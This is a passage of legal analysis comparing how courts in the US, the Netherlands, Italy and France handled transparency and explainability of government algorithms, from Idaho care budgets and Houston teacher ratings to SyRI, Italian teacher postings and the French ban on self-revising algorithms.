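One dispute closely resembles the trade secret arguments in criminal cases. Assessors scored people with a copyrighted booklet, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the questions and answers but could not copy them or use them at a hearing. The publisher said copying would cost it money and let people prepare their answers. Judge Winmill weighed these interests under the *Mathews* test and found the risk of error more serious than the publisher's concerns. Like the New Jersey judges who dealt with DNA software, he thought a protective order and limiting access to the relevant pages could protect the publisher.

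The injunction in Idaho restored about $30 million a year in assistance, according to the ACLU's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Department of Health and Welfare*. Judge Winmill gave preliminary approval to a partial settlement in which the department agreed to let participants and the public inspect and copy its budget methods, including future ones. The department also gave up its right to appeal that part of the judgment.

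### Arkansas and the duty to announce a rule

Arkansas also cut home care by formula, but its courts ruled on how the state had adopted the formula and did not have to decide whether it was accurate or intelligible. For about 17 years, nurses had assessed disabled people and used their own judgement to set weekly hours of care, commonly up to 56. In 2016 the Department of Human Services switched to a system called Resource Utilization Groups, which assigned each person to a tier with a fixed number of hours. The plaintiffs said their hours fell by 43 percent on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. They said the effects included going without food and lying in soiled clothing (Midpage, 2017).

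Seven people sued in January 2017. In *Seven Individuals With Disabilities Continue the Legal Fight* (2017), Legal Aid of Arkansas accused the department of hiding "a secret computer algorithm" from public input. A state statute required agencies to announce a proposed rule before adopting it. The department had published a notice in late 2015 about renewing and combining its home care programmes, but the plaintiffs said the notice did not mention the new way of setting hours. The department answered that it had substantially complied and that recipients knew about the change anyway.

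The Pulaski County Circuit Court, a trial court, temporarily stopped the department from cutting the plaintiffs' hours. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in *Ledgerwood*. It held that the plaintiffs were likely to prove the notice was inadequate, and that money could not make up for the harm they would suffer in the meantime.

Rulemaking duties suit algorithms well because a formula that sets care hours for thousands of people works much like a rule, unlike a nurse's decision about one patient. The agency has to announce the formula before anyone loses care, so outside experts can criticise a method that few recipients could analyse. A court can enforce the duty without statistics by comparing the published notice with the method the agency later used. But an agency can still meet the duty with a bad formula if it announces the formula properly.

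The later history of the case illustrates this weakness. In May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the department from using the formula, which applied to about 8,000 people (Associated Press, 2018), until it had adopted rules for it. The department promptly issued an emergency rule that allowed it to keep using the formula, and Griffen held it in contempt for "willful defiance". In April 2019 the Arkansas Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding by five votes to two (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *Justices overturn contempt of court order*) because the emergency rule did not violate the express terms of Griffen's order (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2019). The justices did not decide whether Griffen had been right to block the emergency rule as well, because they considered that question moot. The state later brought in another system, whose cuts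 TechTonic Justice has documented.

### Why Houston's teachers could not check their scores

Houston's school district could not fully explain its teacher ratings because it did not have the method used to calculate them. From 2011 it rated teachers partly by value-added scores, which measured their students' progress on standardized tests. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with software called EVAAS. Student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014.

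In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas outlined the EVAAS calculation. EVAAS compares the average growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the state average for that grade or course, then divides the difference by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. If a teacher's students fall 3 points short of average growth, a standard error of 2 gives an index of -1.5, which the district rated as "below" average. A standard error of 1.25 gives an index of -2.4, or "well below". An index from -1 up to 1 counted as no detectable difference.

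In 2012 the Houston school district made a low value-added growth score a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract, and it aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. Nine teachers and their union sued. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith, who had authority to decide the case by consent of both sides, ruled in May 2017 on the district's request to dismiss the claims without a trial.

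SAS treated its software as a trade secret and withheld it from both the district and the teachers. The district did not audit the scores it received. During the lawsuit, the teachers' expert saw far more of the code than a teacher could, but still could not reproduce the scores. The district had also told teachers that it could not correct one person's score without paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change all the other scores. A teacher would therefore need the data behind every other teacher's score to verify a single one.

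Judge Smith relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*, a 1982 ruling by the federal appeals court above him. Two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests, and the laboratory had not kept their urine samples. The appeals court held that due process entitled the controllers to test the samples themselves, and that a description of the laboratory's methods was not enough. Smith thought the teachers' argument was stronger in one respect, because laboratories have an established way to detect cocaine, while experts still disagree about how to measure good teaching.

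The district objected that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Smith agreed, but he saw another remedy, "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". A company may keep its method secret, but then a public employer may be unable to use it to dismiss people. The district also argued that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider, much like the argument that had succeeded in *Loomis*. Smith wrote that, given the district's targets for removing teachers, it "beggars belief" that a hearing officer could freely ignore the score.

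He therefore let the procedural due process claim go to trial. His standard is more demanding than the Idaho court's, because a reason detailed enough for the teacher to answer would not have satisfied him unless the teacher could also check the number behind it.

### Why the court tolerated a crude measure

The teachers also argued that value-added scores were too poor a measure to use at all, because they were volatile, disagreed with other measures of good teaching, and were biased against teachers of certain kinds of class. This was a substantive due process claim, which challenges what the state does, however fair its procedures. To defeat such a claim, the state needs only a rational connection between its policy and a legitimate aim. One of the teachers' own experts had accepted that EVAAS scores correlate with a teacher's effect on test results, and other federal courts had already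 upheld similar ratings in Florida and Tennessee. Smith rejected the claim, writing that governments may use "blunt tools". He also dismissed an equal protection claim, and he rejected the argument that the system was too vague, since teachers knew that a low score could end their employment.

Smith distinguished whether SAS calculated a score correctly by its own method from whether that method measures good teaching. Due process let teachers contest the calculation but gave them almost no way to contest the method, so a district could defend a crude formula by publishing it.

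Idaho lost because its tool was unreliable, while Houston could use a blunt one. The difference probably comes from what people were legally entitled to in each case. Idaho's regulations entitled each participant to a budget that reflected an individual measurement of their needs, so a wrong budget denied them something they were owed. Houston's teachers had a right to keep their jobs unless the district had good cause to remove them, but no separate right to the best available measure of their work. Judge Winmill also treated the tool's error rate as part of the *Mathews* test, whereas Judge Smith considered EVAAS's quality under the much more lenient rationality test.

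The procedural claim in the Houston case never reached trial. In October 2017 the district settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores as long as the teachers cannot independently test or challenge those scores, according to a union press release that Ravitch (2017) reprinted in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston*. The AFT, the national teachers' union, says the district also agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs and set up a panel on teacher appraisal. The settlement's immediate effect was modest because the district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. There was no appeal, so Smith's opinion remains a trial court ruling.

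### Medicaid notices since 2024

More recent rulings concern software that decides whether people qualify for Medicaid at all. Tennessee's system, TEDS, applies written rules. Before ending someone's coverage, the state must check whether they qualify under any of dozens of categories, some of which depend on benefits received decades ago. In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee found that programming errors and design defects had led the state to overlook categories, even when it had the necessary information. The court also found that the state's letters to people were misleading because they said the state had considered all the rules and facts.

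An explanation can therefore be clear and still misdescribe what the software did. A person who believed the letter would have had no reason to appeal. Some letters also justified the decision by citing a 95-page compendium of regulations. The court held that this violated both the Medicaid Act and due process, presumably because few people could find the relevant rule in the compendium. The law firm Selendy Gay (2024), which represented the plaintiffs, reported that the court sent the parties to mediation over the scope of an injunction.

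Florida lost a similar case in January 2026. After a six-day trial, Judge Marcia Morales Howard found that the state's letters ending Medicaid coverage "border on the incomprehensible", according to *Case Explainer* (Avery, DeBriere and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers on the winning side. She ordered the state to send proper notices to roughly 500,000 people (WLRN, *Court rules Florida Medicaid termination letters fly in face of federal law*, 2026). Because the case was about what the letters told people, Florida could have lost even if it had calculated every income correctly.

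On November 4, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, upheld the ruling against Florida's Medicaid termination notices. Families could not tell whose coverage was ending or why, Venkatasubban (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds ruling that Florida's Medicaid termination notices were unconstitutional*. The permanent injunction remains in force, according to the National Health Law Program's *Chianne D. et al v. Jason Weida, Middle District of Florida*, and requires the state to give a clear, individual explanation before ending anyone's coverage because of income. The Eleventh Circuit's decision supports the duty to explain more firmly than the Ninth Circuit's ruling in the Idaho case, because the Eleventh Circuit reviewed a judgment after a full trial.

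The Florida case also bears on the third *Mathews* factor, the burden on the government. The state had said it could not fix the letters, but Venkatasubban (2026), in *Florida said it couldn't fix confusing Medicaid notices*, reported in July that the state had fixed them within months under the court's order.

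## Dutch rulings from the AERIUS nitrogen calculator to SyRI

Idaho's care recipients and Houston's teachers had to sue to find out how a formula worked. In a dispute about six farms, the Netherlands' highest general administrative court required the government to publish such information without being asked.

### A nitrogen calculator that anyone could use

Nitrogen from livestock, traffic and industry settles far from its source and harms habitats that depend on poor soil. Too much was falling on 118 of the 162 Dutch nature areas protected under EU law. A national programme that began in 2015 was meant to cut nitrogen and restore habitats, but it also let new economic activity use up part of the expected improvement. Officials had to use software called AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen a proposed farm, road or factory would deposit on each area, and the result determined whether the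 project needed a permit.

The province of Noord-Brabant granted permits to six farms whose nitrogen reached two peat bogs. A local conservation group challenged the permits, arguing among other things that outsiders could hardly find out what assumptions and calculations the programme and AERIUS were based on.

In May 2017 the Raad van State (2017), or Council of State, agreed that partly automated decisions of this kind could be a "black box" to people who wanted to contest them. Someone who cannot check the basis for a permit is at a disadvantage in court against the authority that granted it. The responsible ministers therefore had to publish the choices, data and assumptions fully, in good time and on their own initiative, so that opponents could assess them, or have an expert do so, and dispute them with reasons. Judges also needed this material to decide whether the permits were lawful.

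Anyone could use AERIUS free of charge, and 190 factsheets explained it, as van Amerongen and Schuurmans (2019) point out in *Advies van een deskundige of algoritme*. The Raad van State still found gaps, including one about ammonia, a nitrogen compound that comes mainly from farming. The nitrogen programme relied on a forecast that deposition would keep falling, mostly because of policies already in place. Ammonia emissions had reportedly dropped by almost 70 percent since 1990, yet the concentration in the air had not fallen since 2000. The province said the forecast allowed for this, but none of the documents showed how. An expert who read only the source code could have confirmed every calculation and still missed the problem, because the forecast was an input to the software.

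Van Amerongen and Schuurmans report that the same court narrowed the duty in July 2018, holding that authorities must volunteer only their choices about the data they enter for a particular project. They can withhold the standard inputs until someone asks for them, because publishing everything each time would be too much work. The nitrogen programme ended in May 2019, when the court ruled that it did not comply with EU nature law, mainly because it relied on environmental improvements that were still uncertain, a defect that full transparency would not have fixed.

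### Property values that the authority could not explain

Dutch municipalities value homes for tax using computer models that compare each home's features with those of recently sold ones. One homeowner asked for the land prices the model had used for the home and the properties compared with it. The municipal tax official answered that extracting them from the software was technically impossible.

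The Dutch Supreme Court, which has the last word in tax cases, ruled on this in August 2018. A later opinion by the Parket bij de Hoge Raad (2023), whose advocates general advise the court, quotes the central passage. The Supreme Court accepted that an authority cannot hand over information it cannot consult itself. But when a decision comes wholly or partly from an automated process and the person affected wants to check it, the authority must make the choices, data and assumptions behind it open to inspection, even if nobody has yet put them in a document. A municipality that buys valuation software it cannot explain therefore creates its own legal problem, much as Houston's school district did with its teacher ratings.

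The Supreme Court cited the AERIUS ruling and adopted its reasoning about the unequal positions of the parties. Van Amerongen and Schuurmans trace this reasoning to equality of arms. When a tax official offers a computer's figure as a kind of evidence, the homeowner cannot answer it without knowing what went into it. Equality of arms also limits what the authority must disclose. In both cases, the opponent needed the data and assumptions more than the code.

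A municipality can meet the duty without making the software any easier to understand. When an owner goes to court, van Amerongen and Schuurmans observe, the municipality usually hires a valuer to write a new report, and the parties argue about that. The report typically compares the home with three others, possibly chosen to support the figure, whereas the software uses all the sales in its records. The owner gets an explanation that is easy to follow but does not describe how the software reached the original value. The municipality also has less reason to improve the software. In *Van black box naar glass box*, Kastelein (2023) was still looking for ways to make the modelled values themselves easier to understand.

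An advocate general at the Parket bij de Hoge Raad proposed that judges use the burden of proof when an authority will not or cannot explain its decision. His case concerned a school building that the tax official valued at about €10.2 million and the owner at about €7.9 million. The valuations differed because of percentages in a national valuation guide for what a building is still worth at the end of its expected life. The owner objected that nobody had shown where the percentages came from, and the advocate general could not find out either. He advised that an owner who disputes the guide's general figures should not have to prove them wrong. An authority that cannot support a number would then risk losing on that number, which gives it a better reason to keep records than a duty of transparency alone would. However, an advocate general's advice does not bind the Supreme Court.

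### How SyRI produced a risk report

Equality of arms, which helps people challenge a decision, does little for those who do not know that the government has analysed their data. People were usually in that position with SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), which the Dutch Minister of Social Affairs ran at the request of groups of public bodies, such as municipalities, benefit agencies and the tax administration. These bodies used it to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law.

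The Hague District Court (2020) sets out how it worked. The law allowed SyRI to link 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits and whether a person had health insurance. The court found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that fell outside the list. A project then went through four steps:

1. The participating bodies sent their files to the Benefits Intelligence Agency, a foundation that handles data for municipalities. It linked the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes.
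2. Software compared the coded records with a risk model. A record earned points for each indicator it matched, with more points for rarer indicators, and became a potential hit if the total reached a cut-off.
3. The agency restored the identities behind the hits and passed them to the labour inspectorate, whose analysts removed false alarms and decided who was worth investigating.
4. The minister sent the participating bodies a risk report on each person or company selected.

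A risk report could stay in a register for two years, and the police and prosecutors could ask for it. The law did not require anyone to inform the person it concerned, who could find out by asking to see the register but would first need some reason to ask. The government had given a few examples of indicators, such as a couple who claimed benefits from two addresses but lived at one, or a person who rented several lock-up garages in a neighbourhood and registered several vehicles within a short time. It kept secret the full list of indicators, the risk model and the data used in each project.

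A coalition of civil society groups sued the State over SyRI in 2018, and a trade union federation joined them. Two writers also sued, but the court dismissed their claims because they could not show any concrete link between SyRI and their own lives. Hardly anyone could have shown such a link, because SyRI operated in secret. The case went ahead because Dutch law lets organisations sue in the general interest.

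### A model that the court could not identify

The two sides disagreed about how SyRI worked. The claimants said that it trawled through data about whole neighbourhoods using data mining and deep learning, a way of training large neural networks. The State said that the system compared existing records with "a simple decision tree" and did not predict anyone's behaviour. If the State was right, SyRI was close to a rule-based system that a person could check by hand.

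An opinion from the advisory arm of the Raad van State (2018), which is separate from the judges who decided the AERIUS case, had linked SyRI with self-learning systems. The cabinet replied that this was a mistake. The Hague District Court could not determine who was right because the State had given it no objectively verifiable information about the model. The court was willing to assume from ministers' statements to parliament that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time. But the legislation would have allowed the State to introduce deep learning later, and it expressly allowed changes to the risk model in response to results.

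The court therefore judged the law by what it permitted as well as by what the State said it was doing. This was reasonable because the claimants were challenging the legislation, not an individual risk report. The ruling is also stronger because the State lost even though the court assumed, in the State's favour, that the model was simple. The ruling thus concerns a system that outsiders could not check, whatever technology it used.

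### The steps under Article 8

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to interfere with private life only if the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society. Both sides accepted that SyRI interfered with private life. The court considered the interference serious because of the quantity of data, the secrecy and the lack of notice. It also held that a risk report significantly affected a person, even though it imposed no penalty and did not always lead to an investigation.

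The court did not decide whether the legislation was clear and accessible enough to provide a basis in law. The European Court of Human Rights had also left this question undecided in *S. and Marper v. United Kingdom*, a 2008 case about police storage of fingerprints and DNA, because the safeguards mattered to both legality and necessity.

The court accepted that the State had a pressing need to fight fraud. Social security fraud came to an uncontested €153 million, and welfare fraud to between half a billion and one billion euros. The claimants objected that SyRI projects had produced nothing, but the court replied that the State did not have to prove in advance that the system worked. This was generous to the State, and much more lenient than *Ewert*, in which the Canadian Supreme Court insisted that the prison service check its tools.

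SyRI failed on proportionality, which required a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life. The court interpreted Article 8 in the light of three principles of EU data protection law:

- *Transparency.* The legislation did not say which facts could point to fraud, what type of algorithm the model used or how the inspectorate's analysts made the final selection. A person with a risk report could hardly defend themselves against it, and a person without one could not check that the State had handled their data properly.
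- *Purpose limitation*, which restricts data to the purpose for which an authority collected it.
- *Data minimisation*, which restricts data to what that purpose requires. Each participating body judged whether its own files were necessary, but no independent party looked at the combination before a project began. The steering group that advised the minister consisted of bodies with an interest in catching fraud.

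The State pointed to the analysts as a safeguard, but the court thought them insufficient because their method was also secret. The State had carried out a privacy impact assessment for the legislation before the GDPR applied, but none for the individual projects. The court knew of only five such projects.

The Hague District Court's SyRI ruling did not make risk profiling unlawful in itself. The State had cited rulings in which the Central Appeals Tribunal, the highest court for most social security cases, allowed authorities to compare files to decide whom to inspect. The district court found those cases different because they involved limited data and profiles with an objective justification. It declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect, but left in place public bodies' broader power to share data to combat fraud.

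### Whether disclosure would help fraudsters

The State defended its secrecy by arguing that people who knew the indicators would adjust their behaviour. The court never said whether this gaming argument was true. It called the secrecy a deliberate choice whose consequences the State had to bear. When the State said that the inspectorate had validated the model and verified the indicators, the court replied that it had no insight into that work either.

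The court also refused the claimants' request that the State disclose the risk models and indicators from two projects. It noted that they could use a separate administrative procedure, and that the State did not have to disclose the material just because the legislation was unlawful. The State could therefore keep its model secret while being barred from using SyRI on this legal basis. Judge Smith had taken much the same approach to trade secrets in the Houston school district case.

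The argument that disclosure would help people game the system has some force for SyRI. The State gave the example of someone who claims welfare as a single person and a health care allowance as a married one. If people in that position knew that SyRI compares the two claims, some would tell the truth in both, but others would lie consistently in both. The argument does not apply to some of what the State withheld, however, such as how the inspectorate had tested an indicator.

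The court also left open the possibility of keeping the indicators secret. It objected to the lack of insight into the model "or at least" to the lack of further legal safeguards to make up for it. Such safeguards might include inspection of the model by an independent body before each project, or closed review by a court, at least for the person who sues. The court did not specify how much of this would have been enough, so a government rebuilding SyRI would have to guess. The court also left unclear who must be able to verify the system. It mentioned the person affected, an independent reviewer and the court itself, each of whom would need different information.

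### What the court left undecided

The claimants argued that SyRI discriminated. The State confirmed that it had used the system only in so-called problem districts, and the claimants said that searching only poor neighbourhoods would turn up irregularities there and so confirm those neighbourhoods' reputation. The court accepted that SyRI might make connections based on bias, for example against people with a low income or an immigrant background, and that nobody could tell whether the State had dealt with this risk. It did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. The court struck down the legislation because of the State's secrecy, but that secrecy may also have prevented a finding of discrimination, since the evidence would have had to come from the model and its results.

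The court also avoided ruling on the specific provisions of the GDPR. The claimants argued that a risk report was a solely automated decision under Article 22 because the analysts only removed false positives. The court held that a risk report significantly affected a person, but it did not decide whether the analysts' involvement was meaningful or whether an exception applied. Nor did it rule on the Convention rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy, so equality of arms did not affect the result.

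Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken (2021), in *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*, call the judgment a landmark and one of the first to stop a welfare authority's automated system under Article 8. They focus on how the court brought GDPR principles into the Convention and how much weight it gave to transparency. This approach let the judges strike down a whole scheme without deciding which GDPR article it broke, but it leaves the next claimant with only a general standard to argue from and no answer on Article 22. When Appelman and colleagues wrote, the European Court of Human Rights had not yet confirmed the approach, because it had not considered an automated decision system run by a public authority.

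### After the judgment

The government announced in April 2020 that it would not appeal. The ruling therefore ended SyRI, but no higher Dutch court has reviewed the trial court's interpretation of Article 8.

The government also pursued a broader data-sharing law, the Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden (Data Processing by Partnerships Act). It lets certain partnerships of public bodies, some with private members, pool and analyse personal data to fight problems such as serious crime and large-scale fraud. Critics nicknamed it "Super SyRI", and Appelman and colleagues judged the proposal arguably more invasive than the scheme the court had rejected. The Dutch Senate approved it in 2024, and it took effect in 2025. When a court faults a law for missing safeguards, the legislature can respond with another law, even one that reaches further, as it did here.

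Later Dutch rulings on other systems have addressed some questions that the SyRI court left open. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber's deactivations of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud were automated decisions under Article 22, because the human involvement was little more than symbolic, and that the drivers were entitled to an explanation. On discrimination, the Hague Court of Appeal ruled in February 2023 that the border police may not use ethnicity as a criterion when selecting travellers for checks. Unlike SyRI's opponents, the claimants in that case had an openly defended criterion to challenge.

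## The Italian and French rule that officials must understand their algorithms

Dutch courts required authorities to explain their software mainly so that opponents could check it. Courts in Italy and France also required the authority to understand its software, because the authority has to answer for the decision. Italian judges developed the rule in disputes about teachers' postings, similar to the fictional Caio's. The French rule comes from a review of a data protection statute.

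### How software sent Italian teachers far from home

In 2015 Italy's education ministry began a special plan to give teachers permanent jobs. Phase B of the plan filled vacancies in the regular staff, and phase C added posts for extra teaching and for covering short absences. Teachers applied once for both phases and ranked all the country's provinces by preference. A statute required the ministry to go through each teacher's provinces in that order.

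Software matched teachers to posts. In phase B, it assigned some upper secondary teachers to lower secondary schools in distant provinces, in subjects they had never taught. A few weeks later, in phase C, lower-ranked colleagues received posts in their own subject and home province. The ministry gave no reasons, and the teachers complained that no official had looked at individual cases.

The regional administrative court for Lazio dismissed their claim in 2016. They appealed to the Consiglio di Stato, Italy's highest administrative court, which in 2017 ordered the ministry to look for more suitable local posts without leaving the matter to the software, and the ministry found some. In April 2019 the court ruled for the teachers in *Cons. Stato Sez. VI, n. 2270* (2019). It held that being unable to understand how the algorithm had assigned the posts was enough to invalidate the procedure.

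Under this rule, the Italian teachers won without anyone identifying what had gone wrong in the program, whereas the care recipients in Idaho had to find the errors in a budget formula before a court would rule against it. But the Consiglio di Stato also ruled for the teachers because the results looked irrational and seemed to conflict with the order of preferences in the statute. Judges might be more hesitant to reject an unexplained result that looked sensible.

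Some of the unfairness may also have come from the hiring plan rather than the code. If the ministry filled the phase B posts before it offered the phase C ones, even a flawless program could send a high-ranking teacher far away and leave a post near home for a lower-ranked one. The court could take this into account because it treated the two phases as a single procedure. An expert who examined only the program might have found nothing wrong.

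### What knowability covers

The Consiglio di Stato reasoned that the software applied a general administrative rule that people had written in mathematical form. The rule therefore had to meet the same requirements as any other, including publicity, reasonableness and proportionality. From this the court derived knowability, a stronger form of the ordinary duty of transparency. It covers:

- who wrote the algorithm
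- how they developed it
- how it reaches a decision, including the priorities it applies
- which data it treats as relevant

The authority must also translate the "technical formula" into the legal rule behind it, in terms that citizens and judges can understand, so source code alone would not be enough. For the teachers, this would mean stating, for example, whether a higher rank always took priority over a stronger preference for a province, and what happened when all of someone's preferred posts were taken.

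Judges must be able to review the process as fully as they would review an official's decision. They check how the authority built the program and entered and handled the data, and whether the rule is logical and reasonable. The federal court in Houston allowed much less review, since teachers there could contest the calculation of their scores but had little scope to challenge the method.

The court welcomed automation for repetitive decisions that involve no discretion. It reasoned that a computer cannot exercise discretion, so the authority must do so when it designs the program, by providing a definite answer for every possible case. This fits a rule-based system. A learned model also gives an answer in every case, but nobody chose those answers one by one. The court mentioned deep learning only to say that the authority especially needs to keep testing and updating such systems. Since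 the teachers' case did not depend on a learned model, the remark does not settle how an authority would translate one into a legal rule.

### The three principles

The same section of the Consiglio di Stato returned to the subject in *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019). In a national round of transfers in 2016, software had moved teachers to distant provinces even though there were free posts in the provinces they had requested. The regional court had ruled for the teachers, partly because it held that computers should only assist an administrative procedure and the ministry had left everything to an unknown algorithm. The ministry replied that the algorithm was just its own instructions in mathematical form.

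The Consiglio di Stato dismissed the ministry's appeal, but it was more open to automation than the regional court. It saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to decisions that involve no discretion. It set out three principles, drawn largely from the GDPR, that apply whenever an authority uses an algorithm to make a decision.

The first principle is knowability, which now includes a right to learn that an automated process exists and to receive meaningful information about its logic. The second is that an algorithm may not be the only basis for a decision that significantly affects someone, and a person must be able to check, validate or refute the result. The third is non-discrimination, which requires the authority to use suitable statistical methods, correct inaccurate data and reduce the risk of error. A system that is fully understood and has a human in charge can therefore still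 be unlawful because it discriminates. The teachers had complained about their postings, not about discrimination of this kind, so the case did little to show how a court would apply the third principle.

The judgment also made clear that the authority itself needs transparency, as do the people it affects. The authority must be able to verify that the algorithm's choices and results are logical and lawful, which an official who receives only the output cannot do. The authority also cannot rely on a supplier's confidentiality as an excuse, because a firm that provides a tool for exercising public power accepts the transparency this requires.

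Bravo, in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence by Public Administration* (2020), questions whether this justifies handing over source code when the supplier still owns the rights to it. Lower courts had ordered such disclosure, including for the software that managed teachers' transfers between provinces. He asks whether other means could make an administration transparent with less damage to the supplier's rights. His question has some force, because an authority could describe the priorities and data listed in the 2019 judgments without releasing every line of code. But a description helps only if it matches what the program does, and an independent reviewer needs the code to check that.

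The second principle, which requires a human contribution, is harder to reconcile with the rest of the judgment. The Consiglio di Stato also repeated that authorities should generally be encouraged to use software that leads directly to a final decision in routine cases. If an official must consider each posting, much of the time saved is lost. If a named office only has to answer for the program and correct mistakes that come to light, the principle adds little to ordinary responsibility. The judges referred to a centre of responsibility "able to verify" the decision, which suggests that the official's competence matters more than whether they look at every file.

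### How the principles reached the statute book

In *I principi della legalità algoritmica*, Carloni distinguishes an early phase of the case law from a later one based on the three principles. In the early phase, judges argued about whether software could be more than an aid and whether it could be used in discretionary decisions. A third phase followed when Parliament and the government wrote the principles into legislation.

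The public contracts code of 2023, which the Consiglio di Stato itself drafted at the government's request, includes all three principles in Article 30. A firm bidding for a public contract has a right to know when an automated process concerns it and to receive meaningful information about the logic. A person must be able to check, validate or refute the automated decision, and the contracting authority must take measures to prevent discrimination. The code also addresses a problem the judgments had left to litigation by requiring an authority that buys or commissions such software to secure access to the source code, the documentation and anything else needed to understand how it works. The authority must also list the tools it uses on its website.

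Such a duty would have helped Houston's school district and the Dutch municipality that could not explain its property valuations. Asking for access before signing a contract is much cheaper than suing the supplier later. However, Article 30 covers only software used in public contracting, so it protects firms that bid for contracts. Teachers and benefit claimants still have to rely mostly on the case law and general statutes.

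Law 132 of 2025, Italy's general statute on AI, covers the whole public administration. Article 14 requires authorities to ensure that people can know how an AI system works and trace its use. AI may only support the official's work, and the person who takes the decision remains solely responsible for it. A separate article lists non-discrimination among the law's general principles. Iorio (2026), in *Transparency Warranties for Algorithmic Decisions in Administrative Procedures*, interprets the statute and case law together to mean that a human official must always adopt the final measure. He also holds that the machine's legal reasoning must remain identifiable even when an AI system has determined the content of the decision.

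The 2025 law comes close to the regional court's view that computers should only assist, which the Consiglio di Stato had relaxed in 2019. But the law uses the EU's definition of AI, which is not meant to cover software that only applies rules written by people. A program like the one that assigned the teachers probably falls outside the law, so the case law would still govern it, including the Consiglio di Stato's view that direct automated decisions should be encouraged. The law's stricter rule about human decision-makers applies to systems that learn from data, which officials find hardest to check.

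### The French ban on algorithms that rewrite their rules

France reached a similar position through constitutional review. In 2018 its Parliament widened the circumstances in which an administration could take an individual decision solely by algorithm, and a group of senators challenged the statute before it took effect. The Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews the constitutionality of legislation, upheld this part of the statute in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) but explained its limits. The ruling cannot be appealed and binds all French authorities and courts. The Conseil did not examine any particular program, because it was reviewing a statute.

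The French Constitutional Council read the statute as allowing an algorithm to apply rules and criteria that the administration has defined in advance. An administrative decision based on an algorithm must say so, and the person affected can ask for the algorithm's main characteristics. If the administration cannot disclose how the algorithm works without breaching a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. If the person lodges an administrative appeal, the authority must reconsider the case without relying solely on the algorithm. A fully automated decision may not use sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

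The condition about secrecy resembles the Houston judge's solution, but it is more predictable because an authority knows the consequence before it buys anything.

The last statutory condition was that the administration have command (*maîtrise*) of the processing and any changes to it, so that it could explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the processing worked in their case. The Conseil constitutionnel concluded that an individual administrative decision may not rest solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the administration's control and validation.

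French administrative law requires the authority to tell a person who asks how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used and where they came from, the parameters and their weights as applied to that person, and the operations the program carried out. For a housing benefit, this could be a page of arithmetic with the rule beside each line. The Italian courts' list mainly covers how the system was created and how it works in general, while the French list is closer to giving reasons for the individual decision.

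### Parcoursup and the secrecy of admissions

The French duty is weaker when people share in the decision, as shown by the litigation over Parcoursup, the national platform through which students apply to university courses. The ministry published the code of the program that manages offers nationally. But each course must first rank its applicants, and some did this with the help of their own software, often called "local algorithms".

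The students' union UNEF asked universities for these algorithms. The universities relied on a provision in the education code that protected the secrecy of admissions committees. Applicants could ask for the criteria used and the academic reasons for the decision in their own case, but other people, including a students' union, could get nothing. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, asked the Conseil constitutionnel to decide whether this was constitutional. The Conseil constitutionnel's official commentary on the case is *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020).

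The Conseil constitutionnel upheld the provision in April 2020. It accepted that the secrecy protected the committees' independence. It also reasoned that an algorithm could not be the only basis for an admission decision, because the law required a committee to assess each application's merits. But it held that permanent secrecy towards everyone else would be disproportionate. After each year's national procedure ends, every institution must therefore publish its criteria and state how far it used algorithms.

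So UNEF won the right to a report, but not to the algorithms. The report can show that a course considered applicants' schools, for instance, but it may not show how much this mattered. It also arrives too late for that year's applicants, although the next year's can use it. The decision's weakest point is its reliance on what the law required of the committees. A committee that receives thousands of applications and a ranked spreadsheet may discuss only the applicants near the cut-off. For everyone else, the spreadsheet in practice determines the result, yet the law treats that result as the committee's own assessment.

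### A frozen model

The French ban is easy to apply to software that changes its own rules without anyone reviewing the changes. But with most learned models, a developer trains the model on past cases, fixes its weights and uses that version until someone replaces it.

Suppose an authority trains a model on ten years of benefit applications, freezes it and tests it on files kept out of training. On a literal reading, the ban does not apply, because the model can no longer revise its rules. The authority could also argue that it validated the rules when it approved the test results. The French word *contrôle* gives this argument some support, since it often means checking rather than directing.

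The Conseil constitutionnel derived the ban from the duty to explain, so a model that nobody can explain would be a problem even if it never changed. Freezing a model ensures that two people with the same file get the same result this week and next, but it does not explain that result. An authority can meet the duty with a frozen model whose weights fit in a table, but this is much harder with a network that has millions of weights, and harder still with a large language model.

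It seems that a learned model can satisfy the condition that the administration define the rules in advance, even though its rules are derived from data. Officials who examine a table of weights, remove some and adopt the rest have chosen a rule, even if a computer generated the original weights. The argument is weaker when the officials have seen only an accuracy figure, because they approved a level of performance rather than a rule.

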